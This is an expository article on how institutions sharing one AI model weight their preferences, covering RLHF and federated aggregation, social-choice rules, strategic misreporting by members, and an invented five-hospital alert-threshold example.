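# How to weight institutions when pooling their values into one AI model

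## What is pooled, and why some weighting cannot be avoided

Hospitals, firms and governments sometimes train one AI model together because none of them has enough data or money to train a good one alone. The resulting model has a single set of standards for which mistakes are worse and which kinds of answer to favour. The partners may well disagree about those standards. One model can't follow all their standards at once, so some step in the training has to combine their positions into one, and that step also determines how much each partner counts.

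A *member* is an institution that contributes preferences, data or money to the shared model. *Pooling* means combining the members' preferences into the one set of values the model acts on. Each member has a *weight*, and the weights sum to 1. An *aggregation rule* is the formula, such as a mean, median, majority vote or minimum, that combines the weighted preferences into one result. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how many preferences become one decision, have examined such rules for decades, mostly for elections. Machine learning engineers now apply them too, often unintentionally.

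### How judgements become behaviour

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing until it can continue a passage in a likely way, and the likely ways include rude and harmful ones. To steer it they add *preference training*, which rewards the model for outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, score highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps:

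1. People, whom the field calls annotators, compare or rank several outputs of the model.
2. Where several annotators judged the same outputs, the developers combine their judgements, for instance by majority.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. It can then score any output, including ones that no annotator ever saw.
4. They adjust the main model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

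Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, drops the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves.

Values can enter the model in this process without anyone writing them down. Suppose nurses at one hospital compare pairs of draft answers about chest pain and keep choosing the one that tells the patient to come in. The reward model learns to score such answers highly, and the finished model tells people to come in. Nurses at another hospital, who worry more about a crowded emergency room, would have produced a different default through the same steps.

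The comparisons may come from only a few people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

### Training together without moving the records

Hospitals often can't share patient records with one another, but *federated learning* lets them train a model together anyway. A coordinating server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes. The server merges these changes into a new shared model and sends that out for the next round.

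In *FedPref*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) combined this with preference training. They split one public collection of chest X-ray reports among six simulated hospitals. At each hospital, four existing language models each turned a written report into a structured record of diseases and their locations, and the hospital's own annotations determined which record was best and which was worst. The hospital then trained a small add-on to the shared model on these pairs and sent the server the add-on but no reports.

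Members can also send something smaller than a model update. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), the server sends the model's answers to each member, which scores them with a reward model kept on its own premises and returns only the scores. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), each member encodes its preferences in a "binary selector", and the server aggregates the selectors.

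### Three places where weights enter

The easiest source of weight to overlook is the number of judgements each member supplies. When Anthropic collected comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes the same paper as treating all comparisons as "binary and of equal weight", which gave those workers about 80% of the total weight. Later datasets have many more contributors but are similarly skewed. The 3,603 annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) completed a median of 26 conversations each, but the most prolific completed 249. Training that counts every conversation equally gives that person more than nine times the weight of the median annotator.

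Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the standard method does with such a mixture. Write *sᵢ* for the share of comparisons that come from group *i*, and *pᵢ*(a,b) for the rate at which that group prefers output a to output b. The reward model never learns which group a comparison came from. It sees only the blend,

p(a,b) = Σ sᵢ pᵢ(a,b).

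They proved that, with enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the learned score ranks outputs by how often each wins on average against the alternatives, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. The shares *sᵢ* therefore work as weights whether or not anybody chose them. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. If 80% of its users come from well-off families and prefer other information to details of grants for poor students, grant information wins only about 20% of its comparisons, and training pushes it out of the answers. Training doesn't account for how much the remaining students needed it, because each comparison records only which answer won.

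In federated training, weights are also needed when the server averages the members' updates, and they are usually proportional to the data behind each update. Fan and colleagues weighted each simulated hospital by its number of usable preference pairs, which ranged from 297 to 717 out of 2,961, giving weights from about 10% to 24%. A pair was usable only if its best and worst proposals differed by a set margin. This filter was designed for another purpose, but it gave a hospital with 384 reports and 314 usable pairs more weight than one with 480 reports and 297 usable pairs.

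If members send scores, the choice of weighting arises again when the server combines them. Suppose three members score one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all score another 0.6. The average ranks the first, more divisive answer higher (0.7 against 0.6), while the minimum ranks the second, blander one higher (0.6 against 0.3). Srewa and colleagues compare the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule, using opinion surveys in which each country acts as one member. Their plain average counts every country equally, whatever its population. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), the members jointly train a router that sends each question to the member whose reward model seems most capable of scoring it, so a member may have nearly all the weight on one question and none on the next.

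### Why silence is also a choice

A consortium that specifies no weights still weights its members. Pooling all the data weights them by volume, and averaging the members weights them equally. An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the loss function, the formula for error that training tries to reduce, contains a "hidden ballot", because any such formula amounts to a voting rule when applied to people who disagree. One project can contain two such rules. Fan and colleagues trained with weights proportional to each hospital's number of preference pairs, then chose which training round to keep using a score that counted all six hospitals equally.

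These choices change the finished model, though the size of the effect varies. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Swapping one group for another, such as liberals for conservatives, changed the results by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points. How disagreement was handled mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxic output by roughly 53% more than training on the majority verdict did. Another language model scored the results and matched human experts 85% of the time, so the few-point differences between groups are somewhat uncertain.

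A method that tries to avoid merging the members' preferences can still weight them. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes learning a collection of reward functions in which the fraction preferring one answer over another matches the fraction of annotators who prefer it. Minority views survive in the collection, but their share of it depends on how many annotators hold them, so the makeup of the annotator group sets the weights.

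A better way to avoid weighting is available when the value judgement sits in a setting separate from the model. In August 2025, 731 American hospitals used the same commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Each health system chooses the score at which an alert fires, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Members can then share a model and keep their own values. A chatbot's caution has no separate setting like this, because preference training spreads it through the model's parameters. A separate setting also doesn't help members who all have to use the same one.

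### The five-hospital example

In an invented case of that last kind, five hospitals, A to E, share a model that estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating and alerts staff when the risk is high enough. The hospitals have to agree on one alert threshold. Each states the number of false alarms, *x*, that it would accept to catch one more true case.

| Hospital | Preference judgements supplied | People served | x | Accuracy on yes/no outcome forecasts | Its own threshold, 1/(1+x) |
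|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (university) | 60,000 | 300,000 | 4 | 0.80 | 20% |
| B (regional) | 20,000 | 450,000 | 10 | 0.70 | 9.1% |
| C (rural) | 5,000 | 100,000 | 20 | 0.60 | 4.8% |
| D (specialist) | 10,000 | 50,000 | 6 | 0.90 | 14.3% |
| E (rural) | 5,000 | 100,000 | 20 | 0.60 | 4.8% |

The judgements add up to 100,000 and the people to one million. C and E have the same owner.

The threshold follows from *x* in one line. Among patients whose risk is *p*, alerts bring (1 − p)/p false alarms for each true case, and a hospital accepts that as long as (1 − p)/p < x, which rearranges to

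p > 1/(1 + x).

For hospital A, with x = 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. For C and E, with x = 20, it is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A patient with a 10% risk would trigger a call to a nurse under C's own setting but not under A's.

Medical statisticians use the same relation. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who orders a prostate biopsy once the risk of serious cancer passes 10%. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. This corresponds to x = 9 in the example, where ten biopsies find one cancer and give nine false alarms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* converts a 20% threshold to a harm ratio of four, and *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance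 of prediction models* converts a ratio of four to a threshold of 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2.

Real hospitals may count false alerts differently. Tuttle and colleagues tested the sepsis model at one alert setting and found about 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, but about 24 when they counted every prediction separately. That fourfold gap is nearly as wide as the gap between A's 4 and C's 20, so two hospitals could appear to disagree about values when they had only counted differently. The formula also requires a true probability, which commercial scores may not provide. Wong and colleagues found that the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems. The example avoids both problems by assuming that all five hospitals count the same way and that one in five patients whom the model puts at 20% does deteriorate.

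### Values and evidence

When the five hospitals combine their records to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, they are pooling evidence about something that later events will settle. They pool values when they settle on one *x*, because each hospital's answer to how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case expresses a value, which no later event can prove right or wrong.

Weights that suit pooling evidence may not suit pooling values. D's forecasts are right 90% of the time, which is a good reason to rely on D when estimating risk. It is not a direct reason to prefer D's x of 6 to C's x of 20. That would require an argument that people who forecast well are also better judges of harm. The simulated hospitals of Fan and colleagues all applied the same fixed annotation rule and differed only in the number and mix of their patients. Weighting them by data therefore meant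 weighting evidence, and it sets no precedent for hospitals that disagree about the rule.

Coyne draws a finer distinction between three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence, or hold authority, meaning that their verdict counts because of who they are. The role affects how to combine their answers. When annotators supply evidence about a plain fact, disagreement is partly error, and a majority verdict is defensible because errors in many independent readings tend to cancel out. When they supply evidence about what a community thinks, a percentage is better than a single verdict because it records how opinion is split. When they hold authority, there may be no correct answer to converge on, and the rule for combining answers has to be defended as fair. Coyne also argues that designers can't coherently treat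 annotators as both extending the designers' judgement and holding authority. If the five hospitals discarded every judgement that departed from A's reference answers, the other four would be labelling on A's behalf, even if the hospitals' agreement promised joint control.

In practice *x* rarely reflects values alone. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a preventive heart drug with a 1% chance of a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of an attack by a tenth, it's worth giving to patients whose risk is at least 10%; if it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold is 5%. Those thresholds correspond to *x* values of 9 and 19. Two hospitals could weigh the harms identically and still state numbers that far apart because they read the drug trials differently. Resources also affect *x*. The review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* advises tying alert thresholds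 to staffing and intensive-care beds. It would help the hospitals to ask each other why they chose their numbers before they bargain over weights, since better evidence or more night staff might close part of the gap between 4 and 20.

### Whose view a member states

The *x* in the table is each hospital's official position, approved by its management. Staff and patients may disagree with it. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* found that intensive care nurses and physicians differed over what should guide the alarm limits for heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Nurses considered laboratory values more important than physicians did.

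The gap between professionals and patients can be far wider. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 72 patients and 50 professionals about a scan for bowel cancer, in effect measuring *x*. To find one more cancer, the median professional would accept 1,250 extra false positives and the median patient 4,250. For polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, the figures were 6 for professionals and 22 for patients. The 4,250 may be too low, since it was the highest number offered and 27 patients refused to name any limit. A hospital that asked only its doctors would send the consortium a very different number from one that asked its patients.

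People may not hold such numbers firmly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotation responses express no real preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine them. In Boone's interviews, for example, when participants wouldn't name a limit for cancer, the researchers showed them extra slides on the harms of false positives, and 16 of the 47 then named one.

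A consortium can formally account for these internal differences through *two-tier aggregation*, which pools values first within each institution and then across institutions. This requires a second set of weights. Boone and colleagues had to choose such weights when they reported a combined figure for patients and professionals, and they counted the two groups equally. The combined median was 2,250 for cancer, which fell between the two groups' medians, and 6 for polyps, which was the same as the professionals' median.

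## Why a member's weight differs from its influence

A member's *effective influence*, how much it can change the result, depends on the rest of the procedure as well as the weight the consortium assigns it. In the bowel-scan interviews, for instance, patients had half the weight, but the combined median for polyps stayed at the professionals' number. Weight and influence differ when members use different scales, when the aggregation rule ignores part of what they report, or when a member exaggerates.

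### A weighted sum needs a common scale

The classic case for adding up weighted preferences is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns choices under risk. An alert policy might have a 30% chance of overwhelming the night staff and a 70% chance of working well, and theorists call such an option a lottery. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed group of members with three premises:

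1. The group's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory. That is, some set of numbers, called utilities, describes how good each outcome is, and the group always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average.
2. Each member's own ranking obeys expected utility theory too.
3. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If at least one of those members also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it.

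It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with every wᵢ above zero.

By the third premise, two lotteries that every member finds equally good are equally good for the group, so the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between its utilities for the two, and so is the group's. Only a weighted sum behaves like this for every possible mixture. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors supplied sound ones.

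The theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that it fails when members use their own subjective probabilities. If A and C disagree about how often patients at a given score deteriorate, they need to settle that before the theorem applies to combining their values.

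The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying all of C's utilities by ten leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, but it gives C ten times the influence on the sum unless its weight drops to a tenth. A weight of 20% for C therefore means nothing until the members' utilities share a scale. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about equal weights, which the theorem can't guarantee unless the utility scale has a meaning of its own.

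Suppose A and C score two policies, one with few alerts and one with many. A gives them 8 and 3 out of 10. C gives them 30 and 70 out of 100. With equal weights, the averages are 19 and 36.5, so the policy C prefers wins. If A had used C's scale and written 80 and 30, the same equal weights would have produced averages of 55 and 50, and the policy A prefers would have won.

The same problem can go unnoticed in reward models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard Bradley–Terry formula, in which the gap between two answers' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. A preference rate of *p* corresponds to a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). If 95% of one hospital's nurses prefer an answer, the gap in its reward model is 2.94. If 60% of another hospital's nurses prefer the opposite answer, the gap is 0.41. A server that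 averages the raw scores gives the first hospital about seven times the second's influence on this pair because its nurses agree more with one another, though they might agree about something trivial.

An obvious repair is to rescale every member's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Economists call the resulting sum relative utilitarianism. The main objection is that a member with almost nothing at stake gets the same range as one whose patients may die. The result also depends on which options are listed. In the example, range normalisation produces a tie, since each hospital gives 1 to its favourite and 0 to the other. Suppose a third policy is added, no alerts at all, which is neither hospital's favourite and which A scores at 3 out of 10 and C at 0 out of 100. C's scores become 0.43 for few alerts, 1 for many and 0 for none, while A's are 1, 0 and 0. Few alerts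 now wins by 1.43 to 1, because the new policy replaces few alerts as C's worst option and so raises C's rescaled score for few alerts from 0 to 0.43.

Dividing each member's scores by their standard deviation gives all members the same variance and makes a single extreme option matter less. But it gives more influence to members who care about only one thing. If a member scores nine answers 0 and one answer 1, its standard deviation is 0.3, so the gap between 0 and 1 becomes 3.3 units after dividing. If a member splits the ten answers evenly between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is 0.5, and the same gap becomes 2 units. This method also treats members' stakes as equal when they may differ, and adding near-copies of an answer changes the variance.

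*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) attributes the indeterminacy of Harsanyi's weights to the many valid choices of a common unit. Choosing a normalisation therefore amounts to choosing weights, so a consortium that leaves the normalisation to its engineers is letting them set the weights.

Some economists have doubted that any common unit exists. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts. Rejecting such comparisons limits how members' values can be pooled, as *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises. If members supply only rankings of three or more options, Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule that handles every set of rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, rank two options without regard to a third, and avoid making one member a dictator. Amartya Sen showed that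 allowing some comparisons makes more rules possible. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons and proposes the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a unit. Hospitals can't use that unit because they don't feel happiness, but they could compare missed cases or hours of nursing time.

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, that utilities inferred from choices between lotteries may not measure well-being. A hospital may avoid gambles simply because it is cautious. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was entitled to use that scale. Even if she is right, her argument covers only how to measure one member's utility. She sets aside the separate problem of the exchange rate between members' utilities.

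The hospitals' *x* values do share a unit, false alarms per true case, provided that a false alarm is about equally bad everywhere. The equally weighted mean of 4, 10, 20, 6 and 20 is 12. But each hospital could have stated its alert threshold instead. The five thresholds average 10.6%, which corresponds to an *x* of about 8.5. The result changes even though the hospitals' positions and weights are the same in both calculations.

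### How the aggregation rule turns weights into power

Suppose the hospitals vote on yes-or-no proposals instead, with population weights of 30 for A, 45 for B, 10 for C, 5 for D and 10 for E. A proposal passes if its supporters' weights total more than 50. One way to measure a member's power is to count the possible winning groups that would lose without that member. This count of "swings" is the basis of the Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose invented in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965.

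There are 15 winning groups. Fourteen contain B, which needs at least 10 more votes, so it wins with any partners except D alone. The fifteenth is A, C, D and E, which have 55 votes together.

- B is essential to 13 groups, all of its winning groups except the one containing everybody.
- A is essential to three: A and B; A, B and D; and the group of everyone but B.
- C is also essential to three: B and C; B, C and D; and the group of everyone but B. The same holds for E.
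- D is essential only to the group of everyone but B, which would have exactly 50 without it.

A's 30% therefore gives it no more power than C gets from 10%. A and C each have 3 of the 23 swings, or 13%, while B has 57% of the swings with 45% of the weight. A's extra votes don't add to its power because B needs only 10 more, which C can supply as well as A can.

Each member's power also depends on how large a majority the rules require. If proposals need more than two-thirds of the total weight, a group wins if it contains both A and B, or if it consists of B, C, D and E, whose weights total 70. A now has 7 swings, B has 9, and C, D and E have one each. A used to have the same power as C and now has seven times as much, although no weights have changed.

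The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each hospital tossed a coin. C and E have the same owner and the same *x*, so they will rarely vote on opposite sides, and a forecast of real votes should account for that. The index is more useful for checking a draft constitution, when nobody yet knows what the members will disagree about.

With data-volume weights, hospital A has 60% of the weight and wins every majority vote alone. The other four hospitals share the remaining 40% and have no swings, meaning that none of them can change a result by changing its vote. Penrose's index also underlies the square-root rule for population weights, which a later section covers.

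For a number such as *x*, the hospitals can average their positions or take a *weighted median*. The median is found by ordering the hospitals from the lowest *x* to the highest and adding their weights until the total passes half. With population weights, A (x = 4) and D (x = 6) total 35%, and B (x = 10) brings the total to 80%, so the median is 10. The hospitals would reach the same answer by holding a weighted majority vote on every proposal to raise or lower *x*.

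| Weighting | A | B | C | D | E | Mean *x* | Median *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data volume | 60% | 20% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 7 | 4 |
| Equal institutional | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 12 | 10 |
| Population | 30% | 45% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Expertise | 26.4% | 16.2% | 7.7% | 41.9% | 7.7% | 8.3 | 6 |

Each hospital's expertise weight here is proportional to the logarithm of its odds of a correct forecast, a formula explained in the section on expertise.

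Under the mean, a member's influence is proportional to its weight, so if a member with a weight of 20% raises its *x* by 10, the result rises by 2. Under the median, a small change usually affects the result only if the hospital in the middle makes it. With population weights, B can set any result from 4 to 20, while A could lower its *x* from 4 to 0 without changing the result. Under rules that take the minimum, only the worst-served member's score counts.

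### Exaggerated reports

The hospitals can also misstate their positions. If C reports 40 instead of its true 20, the equally weighted mean rises from 12 to 16, closer to what C wants. By reporting 60, C could bring the mean to exactly 20. A can't do much in response, because *x* can't go below zero. If A reported 0, the mean would fall only from 20 to 19.2.

If the hospitals average thresholds instead, the advantage shifts from C to A. C's report of 40 becomes a threshold of 2.4% and raises the result, converted back to *x*, only from about 8.5 to 8.9. But A could report a threshold of 50% instead of 20% and lower the result to about 5. The choice of unit therefore determines which hospitals can move the result much by exaggerating.

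The equally weighted median stays at 10 whether C reports 20, 40 or 4,000, because C was already above the middle. C could change the median only by reporting less than 10, which would lower it and leave C worse off. The same reasoning applies to A and D on the other side. B has no reason to lie because the median is already its favourite. The median is also the same in either unit, since a threshold of 9.1% is an *x* of 10.

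This protection rests on two assumptions. One is that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning each hospital has a favourite value and likes results less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose C favours 20 but prefers 6 over 10, because 10 false alarms are too many for its one night nurse and too few to justify hiring a second. C then gains by reporting 4, because the reports become 4, 4, 6, 10 and 20, and the median falls from 10 to 6.

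The other assumption is that the hospitals are choosing a single number. Suppose three members are choosing three settings, and each wants a different setting at 1 and the other two at 0. The median for every setting is 0, so no member gets the 1 it wanted. If members care about straight-line distance from their ideal, all three would prefer one-third on each setting, which is 0.82 from each member's ideal, while the median result is 1 away.

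Training a language model involves far more than three dimensions. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the people who label the comparisons misreport their preferences to steer the model. In its example, one labeler disagrees with everyone else and claims to care intensely about a feature of the answers that actually matters to nobody. An existing method that maximises the labelers' total welfare can then produce an almost arbitrarily bad model.

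They also proved that complete protection against lying can greatly reduce welfare. A method is *strategyproof* if no labeler can gain by lying. With *k* labelers and no further assumptions, every strategyproof method has cases in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, or a fifth for five hospitals. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. The median of a single number avoids this result only because single-peakedness rules out the preferences that would let a labeler gain by lying.

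Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates each labeler's reward function separately, takes the median of every coefficient, and picks the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. A labeler then gains little by lying, as long as the model can adjust each feature independently and each labeler's data covers the possible behaviours well. But the bound on lost welfare includes a term that grows with √(d/k), where *d* is the number of features and *k* is the number of labelers. Collecting more data from the same labelers doesn't reduce that term, so a consortium of five that uses many features would get a weak guarantee.

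Medians also have a drawback when everybody is honest. If C discovered that its patients die unusually quickly after a missed warning and sincerely raised its *x* to 200, the median would still be 10. The median doesn't depend on how far each member is from the middle, so it excludes true urgency along with false claims of it.

### What ordinary preference training does

Preference training usually ranks answers by their Borda count, or average win rate, rather than by an explicit mean or median. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this is equivalent to averaging percentiles. Each member places an answer between the bottom (0) and the top (1) of its own list of candidates, and the Borda count is the weighted average of those positions.

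Borda count thus avoids the problem of scale by using only the order of each member's preferences. A hospital that considers an answer deadly and one that finds it slightly worse than the rest can both rank it last. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that when utilities are roughly normally distributed, Borda count underweights very strong likes and dislikes. This hurt the low-income students in their college-admissions example. But they also consider it dangerous to cater to whoever holds the most extreme preferences, so the underweighting can be a safeguard.

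A proof shows that no deterministic method can always rank answers by average utility from one comparison per annotator, even with unlimited data. Ordinary training does get that ranking right if disagreement among annotators follows the same random pattern for every answer, but disagreements about values may well be concentrated on particular answers. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that collecting two comparisons from each annotator, instead of one, can reveal the mix of preferences in the population under fairly mild conditions.

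*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a small example in which Borda count overrides a majority. Two people rank red above green and green above blue. Three rank blue above red and red above green. An option gets one point each time a person ranks it above another option, so red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins even though three of the five people rank blue first.

Three out of five is 60%, which is also A's share of the comparisons under data-volume weighting. If A ranked three draft answers blue, red, green and the other hospitals ranked them red, green, blue, ordinary training would favour red, A's second choice. A majority vote would pick blue, A's first choice, so a 60% share makes A a dictator under majority voting but not under ordinary training.

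A could get around this by lying. If it ranked red last, the scores would be 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive to misreport, which has long been known in Borda elections.

Members can also gain influence by affecting which answers people compare. If someone adds a near-copy of blue that everybody likes slightly less, blue beats one more rival in every ranking and its score rises to 11, while red gains only two wins and reaches 9. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural risk for language models, which tend to generate many versions of the same answer. They describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, though somebody must still define which answers count as similar. A hospital that supplies most of the prompts and draft answers may have influence that the weights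 don't reflect.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training, which looks like noise removal. Halpern and colleagues explain that this step replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. If A supplied 60% of the judgements on every pair and its annotators agreed with one another, A would determine every label.

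### When training overrules a unanimous group

Borda count at least respects unanimity, since if every member prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Real reward models may not do even this. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines two requirements, or axioms. *Pareto optimality* requires the model to rank one answer above another whenever everyone does. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the model to adopt a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can represent it.

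Ge and colleagues studied reward models that score an answer by multiplying each of its numerical features by a learned coefficient and adding up the results. They assumed that each voter's preferences have this form too. Training picks the coefficients that minimise a loss, which penalises disagreement with the voters. Ge and colleagues proved that for a broad class of convex losses, including the one standard in RLHF, the trained model can violate both axioms.

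Their counterexample starts with three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose features lie far apart. A majority of voters rank them in that order, and the rest rank them in reverse. Each answer then gets a near-copy, and every voter prefers the copy of *c* to *c* itself. But the coefficients that best fit the large disputes put *c* above its copy. Correcting that pair would mean changing coefficients that the disputed pairs also depend on, which would add more loss on those pairs than it removed on this one. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the published proof, but the result holds once that value is corrected.

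*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the cause to a limited budget. When members disagree, large score differences increase the loss whichever side the model takes, so training keeps them small. It allocates the limited budget to the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences in features. The model may therefore not reflect the members' agreement on a rare, subtle point.

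These proofs show that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen in large models. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case, since developers often train the features along with the coefficients. But Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They also note that unanimous agreement becomes unlikely with many raters. Five hospitals will agree far more often than a thousand annotators, so this failure matters more for a small consortium.

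Ge and colleagues offer a replacement that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that the model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most head-to-head majority wins. This replaces the loss minimisation used in ordinary training. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data. If the differences between compared answers all have the same length and are spread evenly across every direction, linear models respect unanimity again, though they can still violate majority consistency. A consortium could try to approximate these conditions by choosing its comparison pairs deliberately instead of using whatever pairs its members already have.

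Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as given. They let each answer's score deviate from the linear formula just enough to satisfy the axioms, and they penalise the formula for each comparison it gets wrong. The formula alone scores new answers, so it can still make mistakes. On a dataset of real annotators' judgements, the formula violated the axioms 16.12% less often than standard training did.

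A consortium may not want majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that with two opposed groups, the axiom requires the model to switch from following one group completely to following the other completely when the first group's share falls from 51% to 49%. Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues present as an alternative to reward models, has a similar effect. It trains the model to produce answers that people prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the method in its pure form always gives that answer. In the colour example it would always choose blue, so a hospital with 60% of the judgements would again get the answer it prefers every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes aligning the model in proportion to the size of each group, which would bring a member's influence closer to its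 weight.

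## Weighting by the amount of data contributed

Data-volume weighting gives each member a weight of nᵢ/N, where nᵢ is the number of records or preference judgements it supplied and N is the total. In the five-hospital example, A gets 60% of the weight, and the mean *x* of 7 corresponds to an alert threshold of 12.5%. A patient with a 10% risk would therefore trigger no alert. B, C and E, which serve 650,000 of the million people, would all want one.

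People often conflate two arguments for these weights. The statistical argument is that larger samples are less noisy. The argument from desert is that those who contribute more deserve more. A consortium can accept either argument without the other, and they fail for different reasons when applied to pooling values.

### Federated averaging

The weights nᵢ/N became standard in federated learning through a method called federated averaging. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it for phones, for tasks such as predicting the next word a user will type. After each round of local training, the server averages the phones' copies of the model:

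θ = Σ (nᵢ/N) θᵢ,

where θᵢ stands for the parameters of member *i*'s copy.

The weights are chosen to imitate ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all N examples. Grouped by member, this average is Σ (nᵢ/N) Lᵢ, where member *i* has nᵢ examples with average loss Lᵢ. If every member takes one training step from the same starting model, the weighted average of the results is exactly what the server would have got by taking that step on all the examples together. Taking several local steps only approximates this, but it worked well in the experiments and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication. McMahan and colleagues didn't have to discuss how much each user ought to count, because counting every example equally determines each user's weight.

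If the examples had been assigned to members at random, every member's loss would estimate the same quantity, and the weights would affect only the precision of the result. When the members' data differ systematically, the weights also determine what the model learns. Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, describe the target of federated training as a mixture of the members' data distributions, with the weights as the proportions. If the five hospitals weighted by data volume, they would be training a model for an imaginary region where three in five cases come from A.

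### The statistical argument

Suppose the hospitals want to know how often patients with a certain test result deteriorate. Suppose also that the true rate is the same everywhere, and that each hospital has as many patient records as it has judgements in the example. Weighting by data then gives the most precise estimate the 100,000 records allow. Equal weighting gives C's noisier average the same weight as A's, so its estimate is only as precise as one from about 44,000 pooled records.

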